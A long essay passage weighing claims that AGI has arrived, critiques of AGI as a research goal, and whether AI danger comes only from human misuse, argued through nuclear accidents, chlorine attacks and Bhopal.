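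Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. They didn't say that a system with fewer than eight lacks it, and reading the list that way would be a mistake. The four hardest tasks are converting proofs and producing a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery, so even a system that managed all six easier tasks would need at least one of the prize-worthy works to reach eight. Most adults will never produce any of these. Roytburg nevertheless presents the list as a way to make the standard of a "well-educated adult" tangible, and says that such an adult can write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues more convincingly that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. It also points out that Marcus helped to write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but answered Huang with the harder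 list.

Forrester, a firm that sells advice to businesses, accepts that AGI has arrived. To its credit, it is using criteria it published beforehand, in August 2025. It defines AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals "across domains" by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. Yet its first stage, "competent AGI", needs to work only within a specific domain and under close supervision, so it requires neither the autonomy nor the generality in that definition. Forrester also notes that Astra loses what it learns when the session ends. A company could accept everything Forrester reports about Astra and still reasonably decline to call it AGI.

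### Whether AGI arrived earlier

Before Astra existed, some academics had already declared that AGI had arrived. Early in 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in a *Nature* essay that AI already has human-level intelligence, writing in the subtitle that "the evidence is clear". Part of their evidence is that language models can now pass the Turing test. In a 2025 experiment, people chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, and picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time.

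In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that the essay mistakes good scores for general intelligence and succeeds only by changing what AGI means. They say the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that later writers weakened it as commercial incentives grew, first to performance on benchmarks and then to economically useful work.

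Their history is only half right. Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about replacing people in practical jobs, so defining AGI by work is as old as the phrase. They also appeal to Legg and Hutter's formula, but it only adds up rewards, so it doesn't support their other main argument, that the same behaviour can come from very different processes.

That argument starts with an experiment from the 1960s, in which psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds could then sort pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason about people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues see something similar in language models. When people and models judged the reliability of news sources, they often reached the same verdicts, but only the people became less confident when the evidence was thin.

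The second example is much better than the first because it describes a difference in behaviour. A judge who is equally sure of everything will eventually make mistakes that a careful judge avoids, and a tester can count them. If two systems behaved alike in every situation, including new ones, it is hard to see what practical question would remain. The pigeons fail as general reasoners because they cannot do a slightly different task, which a tester can also observe.

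Other parts of the reply have become less convincing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted AI's early successes on open mathematical problems as fast recombination of known techniques, and noted that some problems stay open because few people have tried them. That explanation doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians have tried to prove. Their economic evidence, such as an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, reflects how fast firms adopt AI as well as what it can do. Their complaints that models lack lasting goals and depend on people to set up and correct their work are harder to dismiss.

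Agüera y Arcas, who dates AGI to the first large language models, had made his case in 2023 with the computer scientist Peter Norvig. They pointed out that the models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much wider range of abilities. One objection is that some people with brain damage lose their language but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so in humans these abilities are separate. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language models are built differently, with no clean division between language and reasoning.

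Some of these disputes are about what "AGI" means, and would continue even if everyone had the same complete record of what Astra can do. Agüera y Arcas thinks that breadth is enough, while Bach wants a system that learns from much less data, but neither needs to deny anything the other says about the models. Brockman's disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues over saved notes is also about the term, since he thinks the method of remembering doesn't matter as long as the system adapts to its user.

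Chen's opponents are also partly arguing about words when they say what the term used to mean. But whether models stay reliable in unfamiliar conditions is a factual question that could be answered from their record. Walsh's objection to Brockman is also factual, since he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. The economist Basil Halperin gave Roytburg an example from an older model, GPT-5.6, which moved his iTunes playlists to Spotify but needed three hours of supervision. One anecdote doesn't settle much. A prospective user would learn more from a few hundred such tasks, with a count of how often someone had to step in, than from either side's definition.

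### What the speakers stood to gain

Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and asked whether he had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang plainly did, since Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web, and hadn't yet booked the revenue from the 400,000 chips he promised. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. Brockman had an incentive too, because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

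None of this makes the claim false, but it does make their word worth less. Suppose everyone has agreed on a definition and a listener thinks it equally likely that Astra meets it or doesn't. Suppose also that Huang would announce AGI with probability 0.95 if it had arrived and 0.90 if it hadn't. After hearing him, the listener should put the chance at

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%,

which is almost where it started. Now suppose Marcus would concede the point with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.02 if it were false. His concession would raise the chance to 0.6 / 0.62, or 97 per cent. His denial, which is what he actually gave, would lower it to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.98), or 29 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show how little an announcement is worth when the speaker would have made it anyway. They also show that interest can't turn a claim into evidence against itself.

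The three declarations show that a speaker's financial interest doesn't determine whether a claim is empty. Huang had the same interest in March as in September. In March he was answering a question that included a definition, so a sceptic could ask him to name the company. His September claim came without a definition, which left a sceptic nothing to ask for. That claim was empty because it lacked a definition, and it would have been equally empty if Huang had owned no shares.

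Huang's statements did not lift Nvidia's share price, if that was his aim. The shares fell 2 per cent on the first day of trading after his post, and 0.3 per cent after the March podcast. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15 per cent, but Luria attributed the gains at such companies to Astra's performance.

Halperin looks for signs of AGI in the bond market instead. If investors expect AI to make the economy grow much faster, interest rates after inflation should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth they expect. Those rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because technology companies are spending so much on data centres, but Astra hardly moved them. Halperin also cites a study by the MIT economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which found that long-term US government bond yields fell on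 average by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases. So investors don't seem to expect explosive growth. This is evidence about the economy, however, and a system could match a well-educated adult at every mental task for years before firms reorganised to use it.

People at the same company also drew different lessons from the same model. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called for extreme caution and expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. Sam Altman had recently allowed on a podcast that AGI was "sort of" here, but called it an "irrelevant marketing term". Walsh agreed with that description but added that the term is "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which in his view needs to achieve AGI to keep raising money. Critics who dismiss claims made by people with a financial interest can't rely much on Altman's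 remark, because he had a financial interest too, with as much riding on OpenAI's reputation as anyone.

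## The proposal to stop treating AGI as the goal of research

In 2025, a year before Huang and Brockman announced that AGI had arrived, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Christopher Graziul and 14 colleagues argued that AI researchers should stop treating it as the goal of their whole field. They wrote *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* for a leading machine-learning conference. They decline to define AGI because they think people who disagree about its definition often disagree about what AI should be for.

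Most AI researchers may not treat AGI as their goal. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) describes a survey of 475 of them by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 77 per cent of respondents put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. But two-thirds of respondents were academics, and only 19 per cent worked in companies. In another survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), 72.5 per cent chose adding to scientific knowledge as a research goal. The proposal therefore matters most for the large companies, which have far more computing power than universities and often name AGI as their aim.

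### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and their colleagues describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each worse.

*Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* is most convincing when it argues that the term creates an illusion of consensus. A funder and a laboratory can agree to "work towards AGI" when the funder wants a program that does office work, as in OpenAI's charter, and the laboratory wants one that learns new puzzles quickly, as in Chollet's definition. They may not notice the difference until they have spent the money. *Unsocial Intelligence*, an earlier paper by three of the sixteen authors, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, classified definitions of AGI and found that they rest on incompatible values and assumptions. The sixteen authors want to bring such disagreements into the open, not end them. Researchers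 who study fairness in algorithms, for instance, now widely accept that some mathematical definitions of fairness conflict, so they have to choose one and defend it.

People presume value-neutrality when they present a choice about what matters as a purely technical one. The position paper's example is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. It is a good example because choosing the measure's reference machine means choosing which problems matter.

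"Generality debt" is a play on technical debt, the extra work programmers create for themselves by taking shortcuts. Suppose a hospital buys a general-purpose chatbot without deciding whether it will book appointments, summarise records or suggest diagnoses. It hasn't decided what would count as a failure, so nobody can test the chatbot properly before patients depend on it. Blili-Hamelin and Graziul's group find eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it accepts and its success on material that wasn't in its training data.

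In a goal lottery, researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives rather than merit. The name echoes Sara Hooker's "hardware lottery", in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware. Neural networks revived in the 2010s partly because chips that do many calculations at once had become widely available, after most of the field had neglected the approach for decades. "Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" describes a similar problem in the race for top benchmark scores, which bring prestige even if the benchmark doesn't resemble real use. It raises the same concern about ARC-AGI, which Chollet designed to encourage new ideas, because press attention can turn that benchmark into another race.

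The trap they call "supercharging bad science" covers several habits. One is using a grand word for a modest result, as when researchers said a model showed "imagination" because it could link objects to their wider visual context. Another is noticing a pattern in the data and then writing as if the experiment had been designed to test for it. These are real problems, but researchers who work on narrow systems have the same habits, and general ability can be studied carefully. Zhu, for example, announced a prediction about the general factor in advance and reported that it had failed.

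The last trap, normalised exclusion, means leaving affected people and outside experts out of decisions about goals. One example is the image-recognition software that labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015. This was a serious failure, but nobody built the software in pursuit of AGI, so replacing AGI as the goal of research would not have prevented it. The position paper's better example is the reported $100 billion profit test, in which two companies privately agreed what would count as success for a technology that OpenAI promises will benefit all of humanity.

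### Many goals in place of one

The paper recommends that researchers state their goals in highly specific language, pursue many goals by many routes, and involve more disciplines and more of the people whom AI affects in choosing those goals. Funders could, for instance, divide computing power more evenly among different approaches instead of devoting most of it to AGI. The paper doesn't list replacement goals, which is consistent with wanting other people to help choose them.

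They also answer researchers who would keep AGI as the goal but define it better. Their main example is the Levels of AGI scheme by Morris and colleagues, which they admit avoids some of the traps. They can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the rest, but they give three reasons for doubting that better definitions are enough. People usually want AGI as a goal because it offers the field one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. The words "general" and "intelligence" also attract hype however carefully researchers define them. And people who pursue AGI tend to focus on the technology and lose sight of whom it should help. If the field must have a single goal, the sixteen suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings".

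That goal is even vaguer than AGI, and people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about intelligence. The sixteen reply that established methods can check whether a technology meets the needs of particular people, such as patients. This is true, but those methods work because someone has first chosen the patients and the need, so the reply supports their call for specific goals better than it supports their slogan.

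The first reason also does not fully support their proposal, since a university can pursue AGI in one laboratory and better weather forecasts in another. Their point about hype is stronger, but it also applies to any term that replaces "AGI".

### Bender and Hanna's charge

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender are harsher. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they call the term "a vague signifier" for a technology that will supposedly bring endless abundance. They also criticize how people use the term, calling it "a means to avoid accountability" for executives who collect billions in private investment and public money.

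Hanna and Bender argue that the term is vague. They cite Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI, and they contrast OpenAI's charter with the profit test in its agreement with Microsoft. These examples show that companies mean different things by AGI, but not that nobody can define it, since Chollet had published a definition in 2019. Hanna and Bender themselves say the profit test was much better defined than the others. It is also the definition most obviously written with investors in mind, so a company's self-interest doesn't always make its terms vague.

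Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as "proficient at one thing", predicting words from other words. This description has held up poorly. Developers begin training these models by having them predict words, but that doesn't limit what the models can do. In 2021 Bender had co-written the paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability without regard to meaning. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, used the phrase as a joke about the proof Alpöge produced with Claude. Hanna and Bender had also scoffed at the idea of programs doing science autonomously. Claude had a human collaborator, so the proof doesn't refute them outright, but it makes their dismissal much harder to defend.

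Their best evidence about motive is what promoters have said in public. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son of SoftBank joined President Trump at a press conference to announce Stargate, a plan to build data centres for OpenAI, and justified the spending by saying that AGI was coming "very, very soon". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said people needn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change.

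The rest of their evidence is weaker. Governor Newsom's hopes of easing traffic and homelessness, and the investor Marc Andreessen's prediction that wages will crash, were about "AI", not AGI. Stargate's backers planned to finance it privately, so it is weak evidence about public spending. Hanna and Bender also argue that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives had passed, but they quote no legislator who gave that reason. The Senate removed the ban that July by 99 votes to 1.

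Promoters who benefit from the term may not have adopted it for that reason. Musser writes that it has "steered trillions of dollars in investment", but also that it was once a rallying term for researchers working through the AI winter of the 1990s, when money and interest had dried up. Goertzel recalls that anyone who talked about building thinking machines then was considered "a nutcase". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls companies' definitions "political instruments", but finds that researchers' definitions narrow the range of possible meanings and give less weight to a profitable product or a single impressive demonstration. Hanna and Bender's charge fits the companies' definitions much better than the researchers'.

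Promoters of AGI might lose little if the term were dropped. Hanna and Bender observe that "AI" used to inspire awe, until marketers overused it and "AGI" took its place. "Superintelligence" could replace "AGI" in the same way. OpenAI has also continued to raise money after Altman called AGI a sloppy term.

### Toner's fuzzy cloud

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, reaches a similar conclusion, but her argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. She thinks AGI was a useful term in the early 2000s, when each AI system did one thing, such as reading postcodes or filtering spam. "General" pointed towards something very different, and people didn't need to say exactly what. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas that looks like a single point from far away.

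AI's abilities have improved unevenly, so current systems meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others. If abilities had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, a system might have met all the definitions at about the same time. In a conversation about AGI in 2026, one person might mean OpenAI's o3 model with tools, another might mean an AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third might mean a conscious machine that works like a brain. Toner thinks the term may have stopped being useful as early as November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was below human level in most ways but clearly general.

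She suggests replacements for two common uses of the term. She says people who expect a sudden change should name what will cause it, such as the full automation of AI research, AI as adaptable as people, AI that needs no humans to supply its energy and chips, or AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration. People who only mean that AI still has a long way to go can say so, or say "superintelligence", which she considers distant enough to be a useful direction. "Superintelligence" is hard to use this way in Washington because Trump's order applies almost the same term to spam filters.

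### Irving's journey to the Bay Area

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving made a comparison that defends the idea of AGI against critics who take growing disagreement about it as a sign that it was always empty. "The Bay Area" is a clear destination for a driver leaving Los Angeles, but it becomes vague when the driver reaches the edge of the Bay Area and has to know which city to go to.

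The geography supports this. San Jose is about 490 kilometres from Los Angeles and San Francisco about 560, in almost exactly the same direction, so two travellers leaving Los Angeles for different cities can share most of the journey. "The Bay Area" describes their destination well enough until they reach Palo Alto, which lies between the two cities. They would have no reason to disagree about the route until then, when they would have to go in nearly opposite directions.

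An earlier LessWrong discussion, *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, used the example of a holiday in New York to make the stronger claim that such disagreement shows AGI is close. One commenter replied that people also disagree heavily about what the second coming will look like, so by that logic it "must be upon us". The reply is fair, because disagreement is to be expected near a real destination, but also if there is no destination at all. Telling which is the case requires other evidence, such as systems that already meet some of the definitions.

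Irving's comparison also assumes that the definitions are as close together as the cities. San Jose and San Francisco are 70 kilometres apart on a journey of 560, or one-eighth of the way. Researchers have used the word AGI since about 2002. Agüera y Arcas's definition requires only breadth, and by his own account it was met by about 2020. Nilsson's employment test requires a system that can do most of the jobs people are paid for, and in late 2026 none can. The gap between the two definitions is therefore at least 6 years out of 24, or a quarter of the time, and it grows every year that Nilsson's test remains unmet. Years are a crude measure of distance, but by this measure the definitions are proportionally at least twice as far apart as the cities.

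Progress toward one of them also doesn't always bring progress toward the others, though the general factor in language models' scores suggests that it does for many of them. The tests and benchmarks that the AGI Society compared with Astra's results include conversation and scientific discovery, but also driving a car and controlling robots in unfamiliar places. A better language model may help with all of these, but robots also need working hands.

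So the comparison holds only loosely, but well enough to rebut the claim that AGI never meant anything. It doesn't support using the word as a target now, because a driver who has reached the edge of the Bay Area needs an address. Toner is asking for a similarly specific target.

### Curing cancer and simulating a brain

Goldfeder and colleagues, who would replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, say that a field's goal should be possible in theory, lead to clear subgoals and have a metric. Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed more demanding rules in 2008 for predicting when research will help to solve a social problem. According to Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes*, the technology must embody most of the cause-and-effect link between the problem and its solution, people must be able to judge the results by fairly uncontroversial criteria, and the research should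 improve a standard technical core that already exists. Sarewitz and Nelson contrast vaccines, which work very reliably, with the teaching of reading, for which nobody has found anything comparably effective, according to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*.

AGI passes only part of this test. Large language models provide a technical core, but people disagree about what would count as success, and AGI isn't a solution to any one problem. The goal of curing cancer is hard to call a mistake, yet it would have done little better on this test in 1971, because cancer is many diseases and researchers understood few of them well.

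*Cell Fusion in the War on Cancer* quotes President Nixon's promise that year of "an intensive campaign to find a cure for cancer", with the kind of effort that had split the atom. For decades the campaign looked like a failure. *The war on cancer* (Brennan, Federico and Dyer, 2010) recalled that Nixon had wanted a cure by 1976, and reported that after 39 years and more than $100 billion, the age-adjusted adult death rate had improved by less than 5 per cent, against more than 64 per cent for heart disease. But the rate had been falling since 1991 and continued to fall. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) estimates that the decline had averted 4.8 million American deaths by 2023. The American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026) adds that 70 per cent of patients now survive for five years, after allowing for other causes of death. Deaths averted are the better measure, because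 earlier diagnosis can raise the five-year survival rate even if patients live no longer than they otherwise would have.

Much of this progress came from people smoking less rather than from a cure. The slogan's main contribution was political. *How vision and leadership shaped the U.S. National Cancer Institute's 50-year journey* credits the language of war with mobilising support for the National Cancer Act of 1971. Laboratories couldn't use the slogan to decide what to do next, but researchers could choose a particular cancer and treatment and count how many patients survived.

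The Human Brain Project shows how an ambitious goal can misdirect work. It began in 2013 with a promise of €1 billion, of which it eventually received €607 million. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the project's founder, Henry Markram, said it could simulate a human brain, cell by cell, within a decade. In 2014 Markram and two other leaders cut much of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a protest letter, and an independent committee told the project to state its goals more clearly and bring the cognitive research back. The project never simulated a whole brain. The neuroscientist David Hansel complained that it had no list of reasonable questions to answer and said, "Basically, the 'goal' was to understand the brain."

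The project mapped about 200 brain regions in three dimensions and led to a 356-patient trial of computer models for planning epilepsy surgery, so the money wasn't wasted. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* says the European Commission's reviewers reached a strongly positive conclusion, but EBRAINS is the project's successor and has an interest in reporting that.

The history of these campaigns and of computer chess supports the sixteen researchers' call for many goals more strongly than their call for specific ones. Vagueness alone doesn't explain the difference between the campaigns. Markram's aim of a cell-by-cell simulation was more specific than Nixon's, but three people could cut a whole line of research that didn't serve it. Cancer researchers shared a loose slogan and worked on many separate problems with their own measures of success. Computer chess had an even more precise goal,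 winning games, and its programmers pursued it with ever faster searches that taught them little about how people choose a move.

### What named capabilities would change

If laboratories replaced the goal of AGI with a list of specific capabilities, outsiders could check their progress more easily. An investor or a regulator could test the claim "By 2028 our system will run a month of our own research without staff" more easily than "We will build AGI by 2028," because it names a specific task. A government could also set different precautions for each capability, since an AI that automates research needs different rules from one that takes over office work.

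Some replacements for the term "AGI" would be no improvement. Of Toner's milestones, the full automation of AI research is fairly easy to check, because a company can count the people still doing it. But "as adaptable as humans" still leaves open which humans are meant, and consciousness is harder to test for than AGI.

A list would also leave things out. A 2018 list of capabilities for next-word predictors would probably not have included arithmetic or computer programming, and breadth matters partly because it produces abilities that nobody thought to list. Developers would train for the items on the list, as they already do for popular benchmarks. The field would also lose a shared goal that helps it raise money. The neuroscientist Timothy O'Leary doubts that the Human Brain Project would have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal", and a list of twelve capabilities would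 probably appeal less to government funders.

The best remedy for the gaps is to add breadth itself to the list, in a measurable form. Nilsson came close in 2005, without using the term AGI, when he called for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. A funder could turn this into a test by drawing 100 occupations at random, giving a system the training a new employee gets in each, and counting how many it learns to do well enough to be paid. If it learned 80, the funder could be fairly confident that it could learn between about 72 and 88 per cent of all occupations. The funder should draw the sample only after the developer has finished training the system, so that nobody can prepare it for those particular jobs.

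## Nuclear and chemical weapons: how much of the danger is human misuse

A system that could learn 80 occupations out of 100 could probably learn to help with some crimes too. People who are sceptical of talk about dangerous machines reply that the danger would then come from the criminal, and they often compare AI to nuclear and chemical weapons. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

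1. Nuclear and chemical weapons are dangerous because people choose to use them harmfully.
2. AI is a technology of the same sort.
3. The danger of AI therefore comes from human misuse and not from the machine.

If the conclusion is true, governments should concentrate on who has access to AI and what they want it for, and need not spend much on finding out what an AI system might do without being asked.

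Researchers seldom make the argument this bluntly. Eden (2016) comes close in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a London think tank, concluding that the risk of AI is "essentially like the risk of any powerful technology". Eden cites the treaties that limit trade in materials for atomic bombs, and a 2015 open letter in which AI researchers compared themselves to chemists and biologists, most of whom do not want to build weapons.

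But Eden also concludes that the risks of AI arise from "indifference, not malevolence", and borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which nobody misuses the technology. Well-meaning programmers give a superintelligence the goal of making paperclips, and it starts turning the Earth into paperclip factories. Eden also compares the danger to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who carelessly sets magical forces to work and loses control of them. So Eden thinks AI resembles other powerful technologies partly because people can lose control of those too, which is a different claim from the misuse thesis.

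Two recent writers on nuclear war seem less worried about AI than about humans or the weapons themselves. Peter W. Singer, who writes about the future of warfare (and is not the philosopher Peter Singer), titled his 2026 essay in AI Frontiers *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. The journalist Joshua Keating said on the Lawfare podcast that when AI and nuclear weapons meet, "it's the nuclear weapons you should be worried about more than the AI".

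### Two bombs over North Carolina

Hiroshima is the best example for the misuse thesis. In August 1945 an American crew dropped an atomic bomb on the city on their government's orders, and three days later another crew bombed Nagasaki. "Misuse" is an awkward word for this, since the bombs worked as designed and the people who ordered the bombings thought they were justified. But the harm happened only because someone chose to cause it.

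In 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up in flight near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and accidentally dropped two hydrogen bombs, both with their switches set to "safe". The Pentagon was then keeping nuclear-armed B-52s in the air around the clock in case of a surprise Soviet attack (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

According to declassified reports in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), each of the two bombs had safety pins that cords would pull out when a crew released it on purpose. As the aircraft broke up, the cords pulled the pins anyway, and both bombs began the sequence of steps that leads to an explosion. One landed almost intact, and only its arming switch, still at "safe", prevented it from going off. The other fell without a working parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but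 also broke the electrical contacts inside.

Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia National Laboratories, wrote in 1969 that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe, according to Connecticut Public (2013). The switch worked that time, but switches of the same kind had failed in other incidents.

A defender of the misuse thesis can correctly answer that people decided to fly armed bombers over North Carolina with some idea of the risk. Earlier bombs kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule until the crew armed them, which made an accidental nuclear explosion almost impossible. By the late 1950s the United States was introducing bombs with the material sealed inside, ready for immediate use. A 1959 Sandia study described safety with such weapons as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages".

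Accepting a risk is different from choosing the harm. If accepting a risk counts as misuse, then every train crash and kitchen fire is misuse too, and the thesis that the danger is human misuse means little more than that people make machines. It also no longer supports the conclusion that the danger lies outside the machine. At Goldsboro, nobody's intentions changed when the aircraft broke up, and the outcome depended on how a switch behaved as the bomb fell.

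The engineers struggled to estimate the danger. After a review in the late 1960s, they aimed to keep the yearly chance of an accidental detonation to no more than one in a million for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts found that they could not calculate how unsafe a weapon was in some kinds of accident. They named four types of weapon that needed urgent attention. Senior officials, noting that no bomb had yet gone off by accident, preferred to do more studies and improve the stockpile gradually.

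### Sunlight on clouds

The 1959 study also warned that people might mistake an accident for the start of a war. A false alarm nearly led to a similar mistake in September 1983, three weeks after the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner. A Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the reports were false.

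Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm. He expected a real American attack to involve a barrage of missiles, since five would not cripple the Soviet Union, and he didn't trust the satellites. Ground-based radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing. Investigators later found that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected off the tops of clouds as launches, according to the National Security Archive. The army first praised Petrov, then reprimanded him for errors in his logbook. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses, an American radar misidentified the rising moon as a Soviet missile in 1960.

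If Petrov had passed the warning on and his leaders had fired their missiles, people would have made the final decision, but they would have believed they were answering an attack. A kinder or more peaceful leader might have believed the same. A better satellite would have reduced this danger, which would have remained even if everyone in both governments who wished the other side harm had been replaced.

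Rare errors of this kind add up. Suppose a serious false alarm occurs once every ten years and each one has a 2 per cent chance of starting a war. Over 50 years there are five alarms, and the chance that at least one of them starts a war is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%.

The figures are invented, but none of them measures anybody's malice.

Arms races are also dangerous because each state can choose sensibly for itself and still produce a result neither wanted. Suppose two rival states each score the possible outcomes out of ten. If both hold back, each gets 6. If both arm, each gets 3, because they have spent a great deal and are no safer. If only one arms, it gets 8 and the other gets 1. Each state does two points better by arming, whatever the other does, so both arm and end up with 3.

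Fear and bad information make this worse. Singer recalls the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. Both gaps were imaginary, but Singer thinks belief in them contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis.

The misuse thesis, that the danger comes *only* from people who choose harm, is false for nuclear weapons. Deliberate use is still the largest part of the nuclear danger in one sense, because the only nuclear weapons that have killed people in war were used on orders.

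### When chlorine is a weapon

Chemical weapons look like a better example for the thesis, because the law defines them by what people intend to do with them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a toxic chemical broadly, as any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The text on the website of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) classes every such chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception applies only if the chemical's type and quantity fit the purpose.

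Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The treaty permits four kinds of purpose:

- peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military uses that don't depend on the chemical's toxicity;
- law enforcement, including riot control.

OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls the second part of the test, about type and quantity, the principle of consistency. This principle gives inspectors something to check besides a person's word. A waterworks that holds ten tonnes of chlorine and uses it up in a month is acting consistently with its stated purpose, but a furniture warehouse with the same amount would have to explain why it had it.

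The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called Schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors visit. Chlorine is not on any of them. Industry produces more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, and The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* argues that no inspection system could cope with such volumes. It adds that none of the negotiators expected anyone to choose chlorine as a weapon again. Russia tends to emphasise the lists over the general criterion, but the treaty states that the lists do not define chemical weapons.

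German forces released about 160 tonnes of chlorine near Ypres, Belgium, on 22 April 1915. EUISS's *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990* treats this attack as the beginning of modern chemical warfare. OPCW (2023) found reasonable grounds to believe that on 7 April 2018 at least one Syrian air force helicopter dropped two yellow cylinders of chlorine on apartment buildings in Douma, killing 43 people whom investigators identified by name.

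EEAS's *Syria* (2026) reports that the investigators published a similar finding in January 2026 about an October 2016 attack on Kafr Zeita, which injured 35 named people. Two months later, OPCW (2026) corrected a table of cylinder markings in the investigators' report and added that industrial gas cylinders are "intended for multiple uses". A cylinder of the kind used at a waterworks can also be dropped from a helicopter as part of a chemical weapon.

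The general purpose criterion therefore makes the first premise of the misuse argument almost true by definition for chemical weapons. A toxic chemical becomes a weapon when someone intends it for a forbidden purpose, so the danger of chemical weapons comes from people's intentions, but the definition can't show that the danger of the chemicals themselves comes from those intentions too.

In June 2022 a crane at the Jordanian port of Aqaba dropped a tank holding about 25 tonnes of chlorine onto the deck of a ship. At least 13 people died and more than 250 went to hospital, according to Chemistry World's *Tanker of gas fell during loading at the port of Aqaba*. The Maritime Executive's *Jordan Dismisses Port Officials Over Deadly Chlorine Gas Accident* (2022) reported that the crane's wire rope was rated for 8.5 tonnes but had lifted four 25-tonne containers that day before it snapped on the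 fifth. The chlorine injured the dockers' lungs as it had injured people's lungs in Douma, although its release in Aqaba was accidental.

### Bhopal

The worst chemical accident on record happened at a pesticide factory in the Indian city of Bhopal. On the night of 2 December 1984, a runaway reaction released about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, an ingredient of the pesticide, over some 90 minutes. The vapour was heavier than air and spread along the ground through crowded neighbourhoods. *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1* reports that more than 200,000 people were potentially exposed.

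Estimates of the death toll at Bhopal vary widely. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* reports more than 3,800 deaths. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* cites estimates of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and another 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades.

The causes were a series of ordinary business decisions. The American company Union Carbide had built the plant on land zoned for light industry, at first only to mix pesticides from ingredients made elsewhere. Competition then led its Indian subsidiary to make the ingredients on site. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* explains that the plant was losing money, so managers cut staff, training, maintenance and the refrigeration that should have kept the stored chemical cold. Large German and Japanese companies considered the chemical too dangerous to store in big tanks.

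Union Carbide has long maintained that a disgruntled worker deliberately put water into the tank at Bhopal. Many investigators reject this, but even if it were true, it wouldn't support the view that the danger comes mainly from human misuse. By the company's own account, the worker meant to spoil a batch of chemicals. Thousands of people died because of what was in the tank and the state of the equipment around it.

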